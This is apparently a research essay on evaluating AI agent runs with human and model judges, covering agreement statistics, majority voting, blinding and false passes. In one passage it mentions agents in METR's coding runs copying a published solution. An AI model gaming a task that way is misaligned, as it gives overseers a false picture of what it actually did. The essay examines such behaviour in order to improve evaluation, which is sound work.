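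The 106 web runs are a better test because outside annotators labelled them. The annotators first judged the runs without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and the verifier's kappa with their labels was 0.39. After reading its verdicts and reasons, they changed 34 labels, 31 of them from success to failure, and kappa rose to 0.63.

The kappa of 0.58 in the table above seems to be based on the later labels. In that comparison, the verifier rejected 31% of the runs that people passed, which is much closer to its 35% against the later labels than to its 62% against the earlier ones. If the later labels were used, the kappa partly reflects how convincing people found the verifier's reasons. The annotators may have been right to change their labels, since the verifier could point to screenshots they had missed, or they may have deferred to it, and kappa would rise in either case.

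Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by testing judges on runs whose right answers are known in advance, as DeepMind did with its reference episodes. Diao and colleagues' damaged videos work in the same way, because they knew what was wrong with each one. The team showed Gemini 4 Argon 15 videos with each defect. Its reports mentioned every grey box, frozen picture and substituted soundtrack, but mentioned the silent passage in only 7 of 15 videos. The reports never mentioned that the sound was delayed, whether by half a second or by one and a half seconds, and often praised the synchronisation.

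Executable checks can also correct human labels on the points they measure. For example, a script may find that a compressed image is 700 kilobytes, which shows that a person was wrong to pass it. But a script can be incomplete and pass a run in which a person sees that the agent has deleted another document. The Youtu-Agent Team suggest combining scripts with model judges for a similar reason. The combination will still miss a mistake that leaves no trace in the screenshots and that nobody thought to test for.

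## Whether judges agree, and what their agreement shows

Researchers who treat human labels as the truth usually defend them by reporting how often the judges agreed. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of runs on which two judges gave the same verdict. It can be high simply because nearly every run fails, as with the Remote Labor Index.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which researchers also use to compare model judges with people, removes the agreement that the judges' pass rates would produce on their own:

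kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two judges would match if each kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Two judges who each pass half the runs at random would both pass a quarter of them and both fail another quarter, so they would match 50% of the time.

The same two judges can get very different kappas for different agents. Suppose they watch 100 runs by a strong agent and 100 by a weak one. In each set they disagree about eight runs, and each judge passes four of those eight.

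| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass the run | 46 | 2 |
| Both judges fail the run | 46 | 90 |
| Only one judge passes the run | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

Each judge passes 6 of the weak agent's 100 runs, so the expected agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. On a widely used scale, the judges' agreement is "almost perfect" for the strong agent and only "fair" for the weak one.

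Some statisticians consider this a defect of kappa, since the judges disagreed equally often in both cases. But the low figure points to a real problem. Of the ten weak-agent runs that at least one judge passed, both judges passed only two. When one judge passes a run, the other does so only a third of the time. Their verdicts are enough to show that the weak agent nearly always fails, but they don't reliably show which runs succeeded.

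No single statistic serves both purposes, so researchers should also publish the counts in the first three rows. Readers can then calculate whichever figure they need.

### Statistics for other designs

Cohen's kappa requires two judges who have both judged every run. Fleiss' kappa works for larger panels by counting the pairs of judges who agree on each run. If four of five judges pass a run, six of the ten pairs agree, so the run scores 0.6. Fleiss' kappa averages these scores and corrects for chance using the pass rate across all verdicts. Different people can judge different runs, but every run needs the same number of verdicts.

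Krippendorff's alpha doesn't have this last requirement. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, and it uses whatever pairs of verdicts exist. A study can therefore combine runs that two people judged with runs that four people judged. Alpha can also treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. It doesn't solve the problem of lopsided pass rates, though, because it is also 0.29 for the weak agent.

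Gwet designed AC1 for that problem. It keeps the form of kappa but sets the expected agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the judges' average pass rate. This value is small when nearly every run fails, so AC1 for the weak agent is 0.91. But AC1 can be misleadingly high. If both judges had failed the same 92 runs and each had passed four that the other failed, AC1 would still be 0.91 even though they never passed the same run. Kappa would be slightly below zero.

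| Design | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two judges who both see every run | Cohen's kappa |
| A larger panel, with equal numbers of verdicts per run | Fleiss' kappa |
| Missing verdicts or graded scores | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Nearly all runs pass, or nearly all fail | Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa, with the counts |

### Recent figures

Nine graduate students labeled the 931 phone runs used to test model judges. Between two and four students judged each run independently, then discussed any disagreement and settled on a label. Wang, Gu and colleagues report that pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average. They give no chance-corrected figure, but 52.8% of the runs were successes according to the final labels, so the agreement expected by chance would be close to 50% and kappa about 0.77.

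*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents that operate a computer can notice and repair their own earlier mistakes. Ten graduate students in AI labelled the runs, marking each item of a rubric and citing the steps that supported their verdict. For three of the agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the runs.

In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two annotators read the records of 216 agent runs with simulated tools and mark each run safe, unsafe or broken by a technical failure. The annotators did not see the verdicts of the study's model judge.

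The table compares these figures with those for the web runs that outside annotators labelled for Rosset and colleagues.

| Runs | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks | 88.4% | About 0.77 (estimated) |
| Computer tasks, EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| Computer tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 |
| Computer tasks, OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 |
| Safety of tool use | 97.2% | Not published |
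| Web tasks | 79.6% | 0.57 |

Raw agreement is highest for OpenCUA, but its kappa is lower than Qwen's. The published figures imply that the students passed about 5% of OpenCUA's work and 11% of Qwen's, so they had more easy failures to agree on when judging OpenCUA.

The figures for computer tasks may be wrong. For both Qwen and EvoCUA, the agreement between two people is the same, to the precision given, as the agreement between people and the paper's model judge. This could be a coincidence, or somebody may have copied the numbers into the wrong table.

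The 97.2% agreement on safety (210 of 216 runs) depends partly on which agents the team chose. Averaged over the benchmark's nine kinds of risk, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was safe 79% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 15% and Qwen3-8B 6%. Someone who called every Claude run safe and every other run unsafe would match the benchmark's verdicts about 86% of the time. Two annotators would probably agree less often if the three agents had similar safety records.

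The study of web runs shows how the base rate can affect kappa in practice. After the annotators read the model judge's reasons and revised their verdicts, disputed outcomes fell from 21 to 18 out of 103, which raised raw agreement from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53.

Kappa fell because the annotators had become stricter. The published figures imply that they passed about 39% of runs before the revision and 25% after it, which raises the agreement expected by chance from 53% to 63%. On the same assumptions, AC1 would have risen from about 0.61 to 0.72. Rosset and colleagues describe the change as a slight improvement in agreement, which is true of raw agreement but not of kappa.

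### Why people agree less about the process

The same annotators also judged how well the agent had carried out each web task, given what the website allowed. They agreed 72.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.45. This agreement differs from their agreement on outcomes by only seven runs, so the difference is weak evidence by itself, but there are good reasons to expect it.

If a shop's login page stops an agent from putting the right product in the basket, the outcome is clearly a failure. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, the agent can still get full marks for process if the obstacle was outside its control, but it loses marks for giving up after one failed attempt. The judge therefore has to decide what else the agent could have tried and how much effort was reasonable.

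Turning a score into a pass-or-fail label adds disagreement. The annotators also scored each run's process from 0 to 1. The team counted 0.8 or more as a pass, so two people who gave 0.78 and 0.82 would count as disagreeing despite their similar scores. Agreement on these labels fell to 68.9% and kappa to 0.36.

Judges may also have to trace a failure back to a mistake the agent made many steps earlier. In the failures that Hu and colleagues examined, a typical error became visible 17 steps after the agent made it. Their annotators marked the step that caused each failure and the type of error, but the paper reports agreement only on whether the agent completed the task. The finding that planning and perception account for 57.3% of root causes therefore rests on labels of unknown reliability.

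Finer categories tend to make agreement harder still. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) defined ten broad types of action, such as planning and retrieval, and divided them into 46 narrower ones. Two of the authors reached a kappa of 0.87 on the broad types and 0.72 on the narrower ones. They tested this on only 20 sentences, taken from papers about agents rather than from recorded runs. The kappas are consistent with agreement on 18 and 15 of those sentences, so the difference may come from three sentences.

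Judges can agree closely on process. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to consider every step of a run and still agreed 97% of the time, probably because each case came with its own written criterion. In one case, a user asks the agent to book theatre seats for "the product leads" with the card used last time, but the agent has no list of the leads and finds several saved cards. The criterion requires the agent to notice both problems before trying to book. Without it, one annotator might have praised the agent for taking the initiative while another failed it for guessing.

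### What more judges buy

A majority vote corrects independent mistakes but not shared ones, and most panels probably make both kinds. In the middle column below, all the judges get the same one run in ten wrong, and their mistakes on the other runs are independent. In every column, each judge is right on 80% of all runs.

| | All mistakes independent | Some mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
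|---|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is right | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Majority of five is right | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| Majority of nine is right | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| Any two judges agree | 68% | 82% | 100% |

In the middle column, adding judges cannot raise accuracy above 90%, because every judge gets the misleading runs wrong. Going from one judge to three removes most of the mistakes that a panel can remove. After that, the money would be better spent on showing the judges more evidence or asking them a clearer question.

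The last row shows why high agreement can be misleading. Each judge's accuracy is the same in all three columns, but as the judges share more of their mistakes, they agree more often and a majority vote becomes less useful. More accurate judges would also agree more often, so an agreement figure alone can't show whether judges are more accurate or share more of their mistakes.

### Settling and dropping disputes

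Researchers often ask two people to judge every run and call in a third only when they disagree. If the judges are independent and each is right 80% of the time, this gives the correct label 89.6% of the time, the same as taking the majority of three judges on every run, but it needs an average of only 2.3 verdicts per run instead of 3. The third judge never sees the 4% of runs that the first two both got wrong.

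For the web runs, a third person broke ties and so decided about a fifth of the outcome labels. Hu and colleagues also used a third judge, but only for the 30% of runs that had two labels. If the reported figures are correct, judges disagreed on EvoCUA's runs 11% of the time. At that rate, double-checking the remaining labels would have changed about 5% of them, assuming a third judge overruled the original label in half of the disagreements.

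Discussion, as in the study of phone runs, lets judges point out what a colleague missed, but it can also favour whoever is more confident or senior. The resulting labels are no longer independent, so a study should report agreement from before the discussion and, ideally, how many verdicts changed in each direction.

Some researchers drop the disputed runs instead. Chen and colleagues removed the six runs on which their two annotators disagreed and found that their model judge matched the human label on 202 of the remaining 210, or 96.2%. The model could have matched at most one annotator on each of the six, so keeping them would have put its average agreement with an annotator between 93.5% and 94.9%.

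The difference is small because there were few disputes. Suppose a model judge matched the annotators on 74 (90%) of the 82 web runs where they agreed on the outcome. It would have to match one annotator and contradict the other on each of the 21 disputed runs, so its average agreement with an annotator across all 103 runs would be only 82%.

Dropping disputed runs can be reasonable for testing a judge on clear cases, and Chen and colleagues say that their result concerns "unambiguous human judgments". But that result doesn't show how the judge will perform on a full set of runs, which includes the hard cases. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing results with and without the disputed runs.

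### When the task description is at fault

Disagreement between judges may be the first sign that the task description has more than one reasonable reading. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is being held. An agent that names the main venue but omits the second, in Mexico City, has arguably answered the question, though someone choosing which city to fly to might disagree.

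They also ask whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy, a rival service. Their guidelines tell judges to focus on the user's main aim, so a booked table can count as a success on either site. This rule should make judges agree more often, but it doesn't show what the user wanted. A user with a Resy gift card could reasonably call the OpenTable booking a failure.

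The pattern of disputes can help distinguish unclear tasks from careless judges. If judges disagree about one run in ten but the disputes are scattered across many tasks, occasional slips are a likely cause. If they disagree about nearly every agent's attempt at the same task, the task's wording may be unclear. The study of phone runs would allow this check, because up to four agents attempted each task.

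Researchers can also show judges some of the same runs again a few weeks later. If a judge gives the same verdict and still disagrees with a colleague, the two probably read the task differently. A changed verdict may mean that the judge was inattentive or that the run is a close call.

Once the designers find an ambiguity, they can rewrite the task description for future runs. But in the runs they have already recorded, the agent followed the old wording. Failing it for breaking an unwritten rule would be unfair, so a split verdict may be the more honest result for those runs.

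### When a few judges give most of the verdicts

A study with 1,000 verdicts may provide much less information than a reader would expect from that number. In the 2022 BASALT competition, about ten of the 65 workers together gave at least a third of the answers. If one of these workers was unusually strict or had an odd preference, that affected more than a hundred answers.

Statisticians can estimate the loss with a standard formula. If each judge gives m verdicts, and ρ measures how much more alike one judge's verdicts are than verdicts from different judges, the effective number of verdicts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Even a small ρ matters when m is large. For 1,000 verdicts, a pass rate near 50% and a ρ of 0.05, the results are:

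| Judges | Verdicts each | Effective number of verdicts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | About 690 | ±3.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | About 170 | ±7.6 points |

Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty from the data by resampling whole judges. They draw judges at random, allowing the same one to appear more than once, and include all of each chosen judge's verdicts. They then recalculate the result, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. This works poorly with very few judges. The safety study had only two annotators, and their agreement is little evidence of how much another pair would have agreed.

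Tasks can create the same problem, because all attempts at one task share its wording and difficulty. The 931 phone runs came from only 289 tasks, so Wang, Gu and colleagues resampled whole tasks to calculate their error bars. The correlation between a model judge's F1 score and how well the judge ranked agents was 0.90, with an error bar from 0.66 to 0.92.

Study design can reduce the harm from differences in how strict judges are. If every judge sees the same mix of agents, a strict judge lowers all the pass rates and the comparison between agents stays roughly fair. But an agent whose runs go mostly to a strict judge will look worse than it is.

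### What agreement can and cannot rule out

Agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. If a run either completed the task or didn't, one of two opposite verdicts must be wrong. The annotators of the web runs disagreed about 20.4% of outcomes, so at least 10.2% of their verdicts were wrong, and their average accuracy was at most 89.8%. This limit applies only to questions of fact, not taste.

Agreement sets no matching lower limit, because judges can make the same mistakes. The people who labelled AgentRewardBench agreed 89.3% of the time. They passed about 27% of the runs, so kappa would be roughly 0.73, which most researchers would accept. Yet Rosset and colleagues' expert re-examined 30 of the successes and rejected 8. The sample is small, so the true share of false passes by that expert's standard could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

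One of the rejected runs shows how judges might share a mistake. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened a listing for a spring mattress whose picture was a phone screenshot. A judge checking quickly would see a screenshot and pass the run, and a second judge could easily do the same.

More than half of the runs in AgentRewardBench reached the step limit, and the human judges marked 94% of those runs as failures. Easy failures like these probably raised the overall agreement without showing whether the judges could recognise a real success.

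To find shared mistakes, somebody has to recheck runs that the judges agreed on, preferably with evidence that the judges didn't have. This need not take much work. If a careful expert rechecks 60 randomly chosen passes and finds nothing wrong, the share of false passes is probably below 5%, at least by that expert's standard.

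## What judges are allowed to know

Judges can make the same mistake because they all missed the same evidence or all know something that sways them. If a research team tells its judges which of two agents is its new one, most of the judges may favor the new agent.

Blinding means withholding information that should not affect the verdict.

| Information withheld | Bias this prevents |
|---|---|
| Which agent made the run | Judges favour a well-known developer, or the team that hired them |
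| Whether a person or an AI made it | Judges hold people and AI systems to different standards |
| What the researchers hope to find | Judges settle doubtful cases in favour of the expected result |
| Automatic scores | Judges follow the score, so their verdicts no longer check it |
| Other judges' verdicts | Judges defer to a colleague, and agreement looks higher than it is |

These biases can affect verdicts most when the success criteria are vague. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall three of them watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. With criteria that vague, a judge who hoped the robot would do well could have passed it in good faith. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed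 the behaviour write detailed criteria beforehand and that somebody else apply them, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording.

### Sides, order and assignment

Judges who don't know which agent made a run may still favour the video on the left, or become stricter as they tire. Suppose two agents are equally good and judges pick the left-hand video 55% of the time. An agent that always appears on the left will win 55% of its comparisons, but it will win 50% if it appears on each side equally often.

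With three agents, six judges can balance how often each agent's run appears on the left or right and the order of the comparisons. The first, second and third comparisons each use a different test world, so no judge watches the same recording twice.

| | First comparison | Second comparison | Third comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A–B | B–C | C–A |
| Judge 2 | B–C | C–A | A–B |
| Judge 3 | C–A | A–B | B–C |
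| Judge 4 | A–C | C–B | B–A |
| Judge 5 | C–B | B–A | A–C |
| Judge 6 | B–A | A–C | C–B |

Every judge sees each agent once on each side. Every pair appears twice in each column, so tiredness and differences between the worlds affect all three pairs alike. Each pair appears three times in each order. The team should assign the letters to the agents, and the judges to the rows, at random.

Large studies often randomise the side for each judge separately and rely on each agent appearing on each side about equally often. The team can check whether judges favour one side by counting how often each side won.

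Order matters even more with physical robots, because the equipment and the room change over time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding agent before and after somebody reorganised their laboratory. From the same four starting arrangements, it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before and 0 of 8 afterwards. Testing one agent before the change and a rival after it would have made the rival look much worse.

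The usual remedy is to interleave the agents. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes interleaving versions of a two-armed robot's control model to compare them. The operator runs every version, in random order, from one starting arrangement before moving on to the next, and does not know which version is running. Changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention then affect all the versions about equally.

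### Blind trials with real robots

In a robot trial, the judge often also operates the robot, so knowing which agent is running could change the run as well as the verdict. An operator who favours one agent might place an object slightly closer to the gripper or give that agent more time before stopping it.

Extra time can raise an agent's success rate a lot. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tested whether training a robot on many tasks helps it with each one. Robots turned a mug the right way up more often on real hardware, where the operator decided when to stop, than in a simulation with a fixed time limit. When the team cut the real runs off at the simulation's limit, success fell to a similarly low rate.

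The institute did its 1,800 real-world runs blind and in random order, with 50 runs per task for each agent under each set of conditions. A lenient operator could therefore have raised every agent's success rate, but would have had trouble favouring one agent. This fits the team's advice to rely mainly on relative success rates, since absolute rates depend heavily on how hard the team made the tasks.

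*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) describes blind testing at seven universities. When an evaluator requests a test, a central server picks two agents at random from a pool of seven. The evaluator sees only the network addresses of the computers running the agents. The evaluator then arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs the agents one after the other from closely matched starting positions. They score each agent's progress from 0 to 100, choose the one they preferred, and explain why.

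The evaluator chooses the task after the server has picked the agents. Without blinding, they could choose a task that suited their favourite, perhaps without meaning to. They may well have a favourite, because evaluators earn credits they can spend on having their own agents tested.

The blinding may be slightly imperfect. The system assumes that people who submit an agent host it themselves, so an evaluator who submitted one might recognise the address of their own machine. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the system against evaluators who deliberately give misleading answers.

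The study collected 612 comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five agents on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the comparisons matched the ranking from all the runs better than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did. This is good evidence for testing on varied tasks but little evidence about blinding, because the study did not compare blind evaluators with informed ones.

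Letting evaluators choose their own tasks also makes it difficult to run experiments that change only one factor, according to *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later robot benchmark that also uses paired trials. The Toyota trials are better suited to testing one factor at a time.

### Hiding names in comparisons of AI-made work

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more thorough blind protocols. Its benchmark, Video2World, gives a coding agent a video of a person or robot handling objects. The agent has to rebuild the scene in a simulator and program a simulated robot to repeat the action. Human raters watched the original video alongside two reconstructions and chose the more faithful one.

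The pool contained nine agents and a set of reconstructions made with human help. The team used case identifiers, task categories and running counts of assignments to choose which pairs to show. It did not look at automatic scores or earlier verdicts, so it could not select, even unintentionally, the cases in which a favoured agent had done well.

Each comparison went to three raters. The software randomised the sides separately for each rater and shuffled the order of the questions. It hid the agents' names, the automatic scores and the other raters' answers, and the video URLs revealed none of this information. The human-assisted reconstructions appeared as ordinary candidates. Raters had to play at least 90% of each video before they could state a preference.

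Raters showed no sign of favouring one side, preferring the reconstruction in position A 79 times and the one in position B 82 times. But all three raters of a comparison gave the same answer in only 31 of 81 cases, counting "equivalent" and "both poor" as ties. When the team secretly repeated one comparison for each of the 12 raters, with the sides randomised again, 8 gave the same answer as before. Blinding can stop raters from leaning towards a favourite, but they can still give inconsistent answers when a comparison is hard.

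The team had planned 135 comparisons, three for each possible pairing of the ten candidates, but could use only 83, mainly because it lacked complete or verifiable recordings for the rest. This also left the design unbalanced, and two pairings had no usable comparisons.

The choice of raters is a bigger weakness. All 12 either co-wrote the paper or worked for the company involved. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the labels does not rule out that the raters had seen the outputs before. They also report that the raters did not know the specific purpose of the experiment, which is hard to believe of those who co-wrote the paper.

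In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested EvalAgent, their system that reads an agent's code and writes a plan and a program for evaluating the agent. Three experts who had not helped build EvalAgent compared its plans and code with a rival system's, so they judged these materials rather than an agent's run. Each expert had two hours of training, including five practice cases and a calibration round. They didn't know which system had produced which output, and the outputs were randomly assigned to sides. A case took 68 minutes on average, so the 40 cases would have taken each expert about 45 hours.

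The experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of their judgments, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92. But all 40 cases compared the same two systems, and the rival tended to write far longer plans and several times as much code. After a few cases, an attentive expert could probably tell the two apart even with the names hidden. The rubric also told the experts to prefer the shorter plan when both were equally complete. That may be a sensible preference for code that has to be maintained, but it let the experts see which style the rubric favoured. The high kappa shows that they applied the rubric consistently, but they could have done so even if they recognised the systems.

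### How labels and earlier verdicts change judgments

The clearest evidence that a label affects judgment comes from experiments outside agent evaluation. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed people AI-made paintings labelled at random as the work of a person or an AI. People rated the paintings with the human label higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, ran a similar test with persuasive writing, such as advertisements. Readers thought better of a text when they learned that a human expert had written it, but learning that an AI was involved did not lower their opinion.

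In both experiments, people judged work more favorably when it was labeled as human. If judges of agents react the same way, an unblinded comparison with human work would make agents look worse than they are. It is unclear how far this applies to questions of fact, such as whether a file has been saved. Judges who build AI systems for a living may well favor the agents instead.

Hiding which system made each output matters most for narrow wins, which often decide prizes and the top places on leaderboards. Suppose two systems are equally good, and knowledge of the maker decides some share of the verdicts, always in favour of the same system, while the rest split evenly. That share only has to be 10% to produce a 55% win rate. *VideoGen-Agent* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people preferred its tool-using video agent to the strongest single model in 84.3% of comparisons. For two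 equal systems to produce that result, knowledge of the maker would have to decide about 69% of verdicts.

A machine's verdict can influence judges even more than a label can. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

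This makes it harder to interpret the labels that Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed after reading a model judge's reasons. The team could have told corrections apart from deference to the model by including a few model verdicts known to be wrong and counting how many the annotators accepted.

People also defer to other people, and *OSWorld-Pro* has a good safeguard against this. Wang and colleagues originally planned for an experienced reviewer to read each annotator's labels and comment on them. Reviewers could point out individual problems, but the tasks were so long that they struggled to give comprehensive feedback. The team therefore had each reviewer label the whole task before seeing the annotator's labels. The software then highlighted the differences for the two to discuss.

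The table shows how well the two independent sets of labels agreed.

| Question about each step | Cohen's kappa before discussion |
|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 0.987 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 0.940 |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.869 |
| Was the subgoal possible? | 0.847 |

If the reviewers had started from the annotators' labels, these figures would probably have been higher, and they would have been less informative. Wang and colleagues also banned annotators from using language models and checked for suspicious repetition and timing. Otherwise, two annotators might have agreed because they had asked the same model.

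### The "players" in BASALT

The 2022 BASALT form used the word "player" for whoever was in each video, which was sensible because the pool included two human experts as well as the agents. But the form also included a question about which player seemed more human-like, which may have hinted to judges that some players were not human.

That question prompts judges to think about who made each run. Judges also answered it before giving their overall verdict, so a judge who had just decided that the player on the left was a person may have been more likely to call that player better. Some of that effect might be legitimate, since smooth, purposeful movement is reasonable to value. But if judges prefer human-looking play for its own sake, the overall verdict partly measures resemblance to people, which was not part of the task description.

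No machine-learning agent beat the human players on this question, so the neutral wording probably didn't hide which players were people, at least from judges who saw a person beside a clumsy agent.

The question could not influence the overall verdict if it were on a second page that judges reached only after submitting that verdict. The organisers could also have asked a separate group of judges.

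### Checking whether judges could tell

Even with names removed, style sometimes revealed which model had produced the work in GDPval. Teams can standardise some of the presentation, as Tang and colleagues did by showing every video at the same size and without sound. They kept the original speed and all the waiting time. They were right to keep the waiting time, because removing it would have hidden a real difference between the agents.

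Evaluators can test directly whether blinding worked by asking judges, after they submit their verdicts, to guess which run came from which maker and say how sure they are. If there are two possible makers and judges know nothing, about half the guesses will be right. In 100 independent guesses, luck alone would produce 60 or more correct answers only about 3% of the time. As with verdicts, the evidence would be weaker if many of the guesses came from a few judges. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report such a test in their accounts of their human studies.

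Correct guesses don't prove that the verdicts were biased. A judge may assume that the better run came from the newer agent, and will often be right if the newer agent is better. The team can reduce this problem by looking only at comparisons where both runs clearly did the task. If judges still guess well on those, they are probably recognising a style.

Blinding may have failed even if judges guess the maker correctly about 50% of the time, especially when they make few guesses. With 20 guesses, judges who can tell the makers apart 65% of the time would usually get fewer than the 15 correct answers needed to show convincingly that they do better than chance.

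If an agent's style can't be hidden, the team can measure how much knowing its maker affects the judges' decisions. The team can show the same runs to two groups of judges, swap the makers' names for one group, and tell the judges about the swap afterwards. Any consistent difference between the groups must come from the names, because the runs are identical.

### Evidence that has to stay visible

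Some information that judges need for a correct verdict also reveals which model they are judging. An agent's action log may contain the model's name or explanations in its characteristic style. The log may also be the only record that the agent copied a published solution, as METR discovered in some of its coding runs. In that case, withholding the log would protect the judge from bias but cause them to pass a run that should have failed.

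The simplest fix is to delete names from the log and leave the actions in. If the writing style still identifies the model, judges can give one verdict before they read the log and another afterwards, with a reason for any change. Judges may be reluctant to reverse their first verdict, but the team can compare the two to see what changed after they read the log.

Judges also need to know what counts as the agent's fault. In the Video2World study, all six "unable to judge" answers came from two comparisons in which neither agent had produced a working reconstruction. "Both poor" would arguably have been the right answer, but the form combined being unable to judge and playback problems in one option. A judge who sees a failure notice instead of a video has to know that the agent caused the failure. Evaluators can explain this on the form without naming the agent.

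With robots, someone also has to know enough to keep the trial safe. Before RoboArena's blind trials begin, a specially trained evaluator tries each new agent on a few tasks, ready to stop it if it might damage the equipment. Only agents that pass enter the pool, so the other evaluators can work without knowing which agent they have been given.

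## Whether judges mistake a good appearance for a completed task

A judge who doesn't know which agent made a run can still credit that agent with work it did not do. *CUARewardBench* describes a run in which the agent had to strike through a line of text. The agent selected all but the last few characters and applied the formatting. A model judge passed the run, and a person could have made the same mistake.

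The screenshot might have been too blurred to show the end of the line. Or it might have been sharp, and the judge only glanced at it. Or the agent's quick, tidy work might have made the judge too generous about the result. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which one pleasing quality raises a person's opinion of other, largely unrelated qualities.

The remedy depends on the cause. Extra time won't help a judge whose evidence is incomplete, nor will a sharper screenshot help one who barely looks at it.

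### A test that separates the causes

Researchers can investigate why judges pass defective runs by showing runs with a known defect to several groups of judges and changing one thing for each group. The invented figures below give the share of judges who would pass a defective run if a single cause accounted for nearly all the mistakes.

| What the judges get | Missing evidence | Careless looking | Halo effect |
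|---|---|---|---|
| The polished run and the usual form | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The same run with the polish removed | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| The polished run and a direct question about the defect | 60% | 15% | 40% |
| The polished run and the finished file | 15% | 60% | 60% |

To remove the polish, an evaluator could replace a confident closing message with a neutral one and leave the work unchanged. A direct question, such as "Does the line run through the last word?", makes a careless judge look at the work. It helps less against the halo effect, because a good impression can also bias the answer to a factual question. If many judges answer "cannot tell", the evidence is probably inadequate.

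Real mistakes will have mixed causes, so researchers should look for the change that most reduces how often judges pass failed runs. Every group also needs some successful runs, because a question that made judges suspicious of everything would otherwise seem to solve the problem.

An easier check is to withhold the task description. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of model judges for long computer tasks, compares runs that match their instructions with runs whose instructions were swapped, so that they narrowly miss what the user asked for. When the model Qwen 3.6 27B was given the runs without instructions, it rated 98.9% of both groups successful. It had no information about what the work was for, so work that looked competent was enough to get a success rating. The same check on people would show how much of their approval depends on appearance.

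The Youtu-Agent Team sorted 53 mistakes made by its best single model judge by cause. In 16 the judge misread the screen, in 9 it misunderstood an action, and in 19 it had the facts right but reasoned badly. Only one mistake, about the compressed image, came from missing evidence. In the other 8, the judge lacked knowledge. For example, it passed an agent that magnified the whole screen when the user wanted larger text, because it didn't know that the computer had separate settings for the two. The 53 mistakes include successful runs that the judge marked as failures, and human judges may make each kind of mistake in different proportions. But lack of knowledge also causes false passes, and looking more carefully wouldn't prevent those.

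### False passes in human labels

When Rosset and colleagues rechecked AgentRewardBench, an expert on their team rejected 8 of 30 runs that people had passed. How far that figure applies to the benchmark's other labels depends on how the team chose the 30 runs.

The team drew the 30 at random from what it called the "highest quality" successes, leaving out runs that had reached the step limit. It doesn't define "highest quality". If it chose the most convincing successes, the remaining ones may contain more errors. But the expert presumably knew that people had passed every run in the sample. The expert also didn't recheck any failures, so the exercise could lower the success rate but not raise it.

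The 8 out of 30 is the share of rechecked passes that were wrong. Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate, but that term means the share of unsuccessful runs that people passed. Estimating that rate would also require rechecking the runs that people marked as failures. People passed 312 of the 595 runs that agents ended themselves. If 8 in 30 of those passes were wrong, and all the failures were marked correctly, the success rate would fall from 52% to about 38%.

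The annotators could see the phone screenshot that passed as a desktop one, so missing evidence doesn't explain that error. Rosset and colleagues illustrate only this one of the eight errors, so the causes of the other seven are unknown.

One of the outside annotators who labelled web runs for the same team gave a fuller account, describing four cases in which a model judge's reasons had exposed a mistake.

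| Task | What looked right | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods | The agent found the right page and read the names | It never gave the user the list |
| Find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions | It set the right filters and sorted by price | A cheaper car was still visible in the results |
| Describe the services at UPS pickup points | It found the locations and listed plausible services | No screenshot showed those services |
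| Find a weekly house cleaner | It chose a weekly filter on one site | It recommended a cleaner from another source, without evidence of weekly visits |

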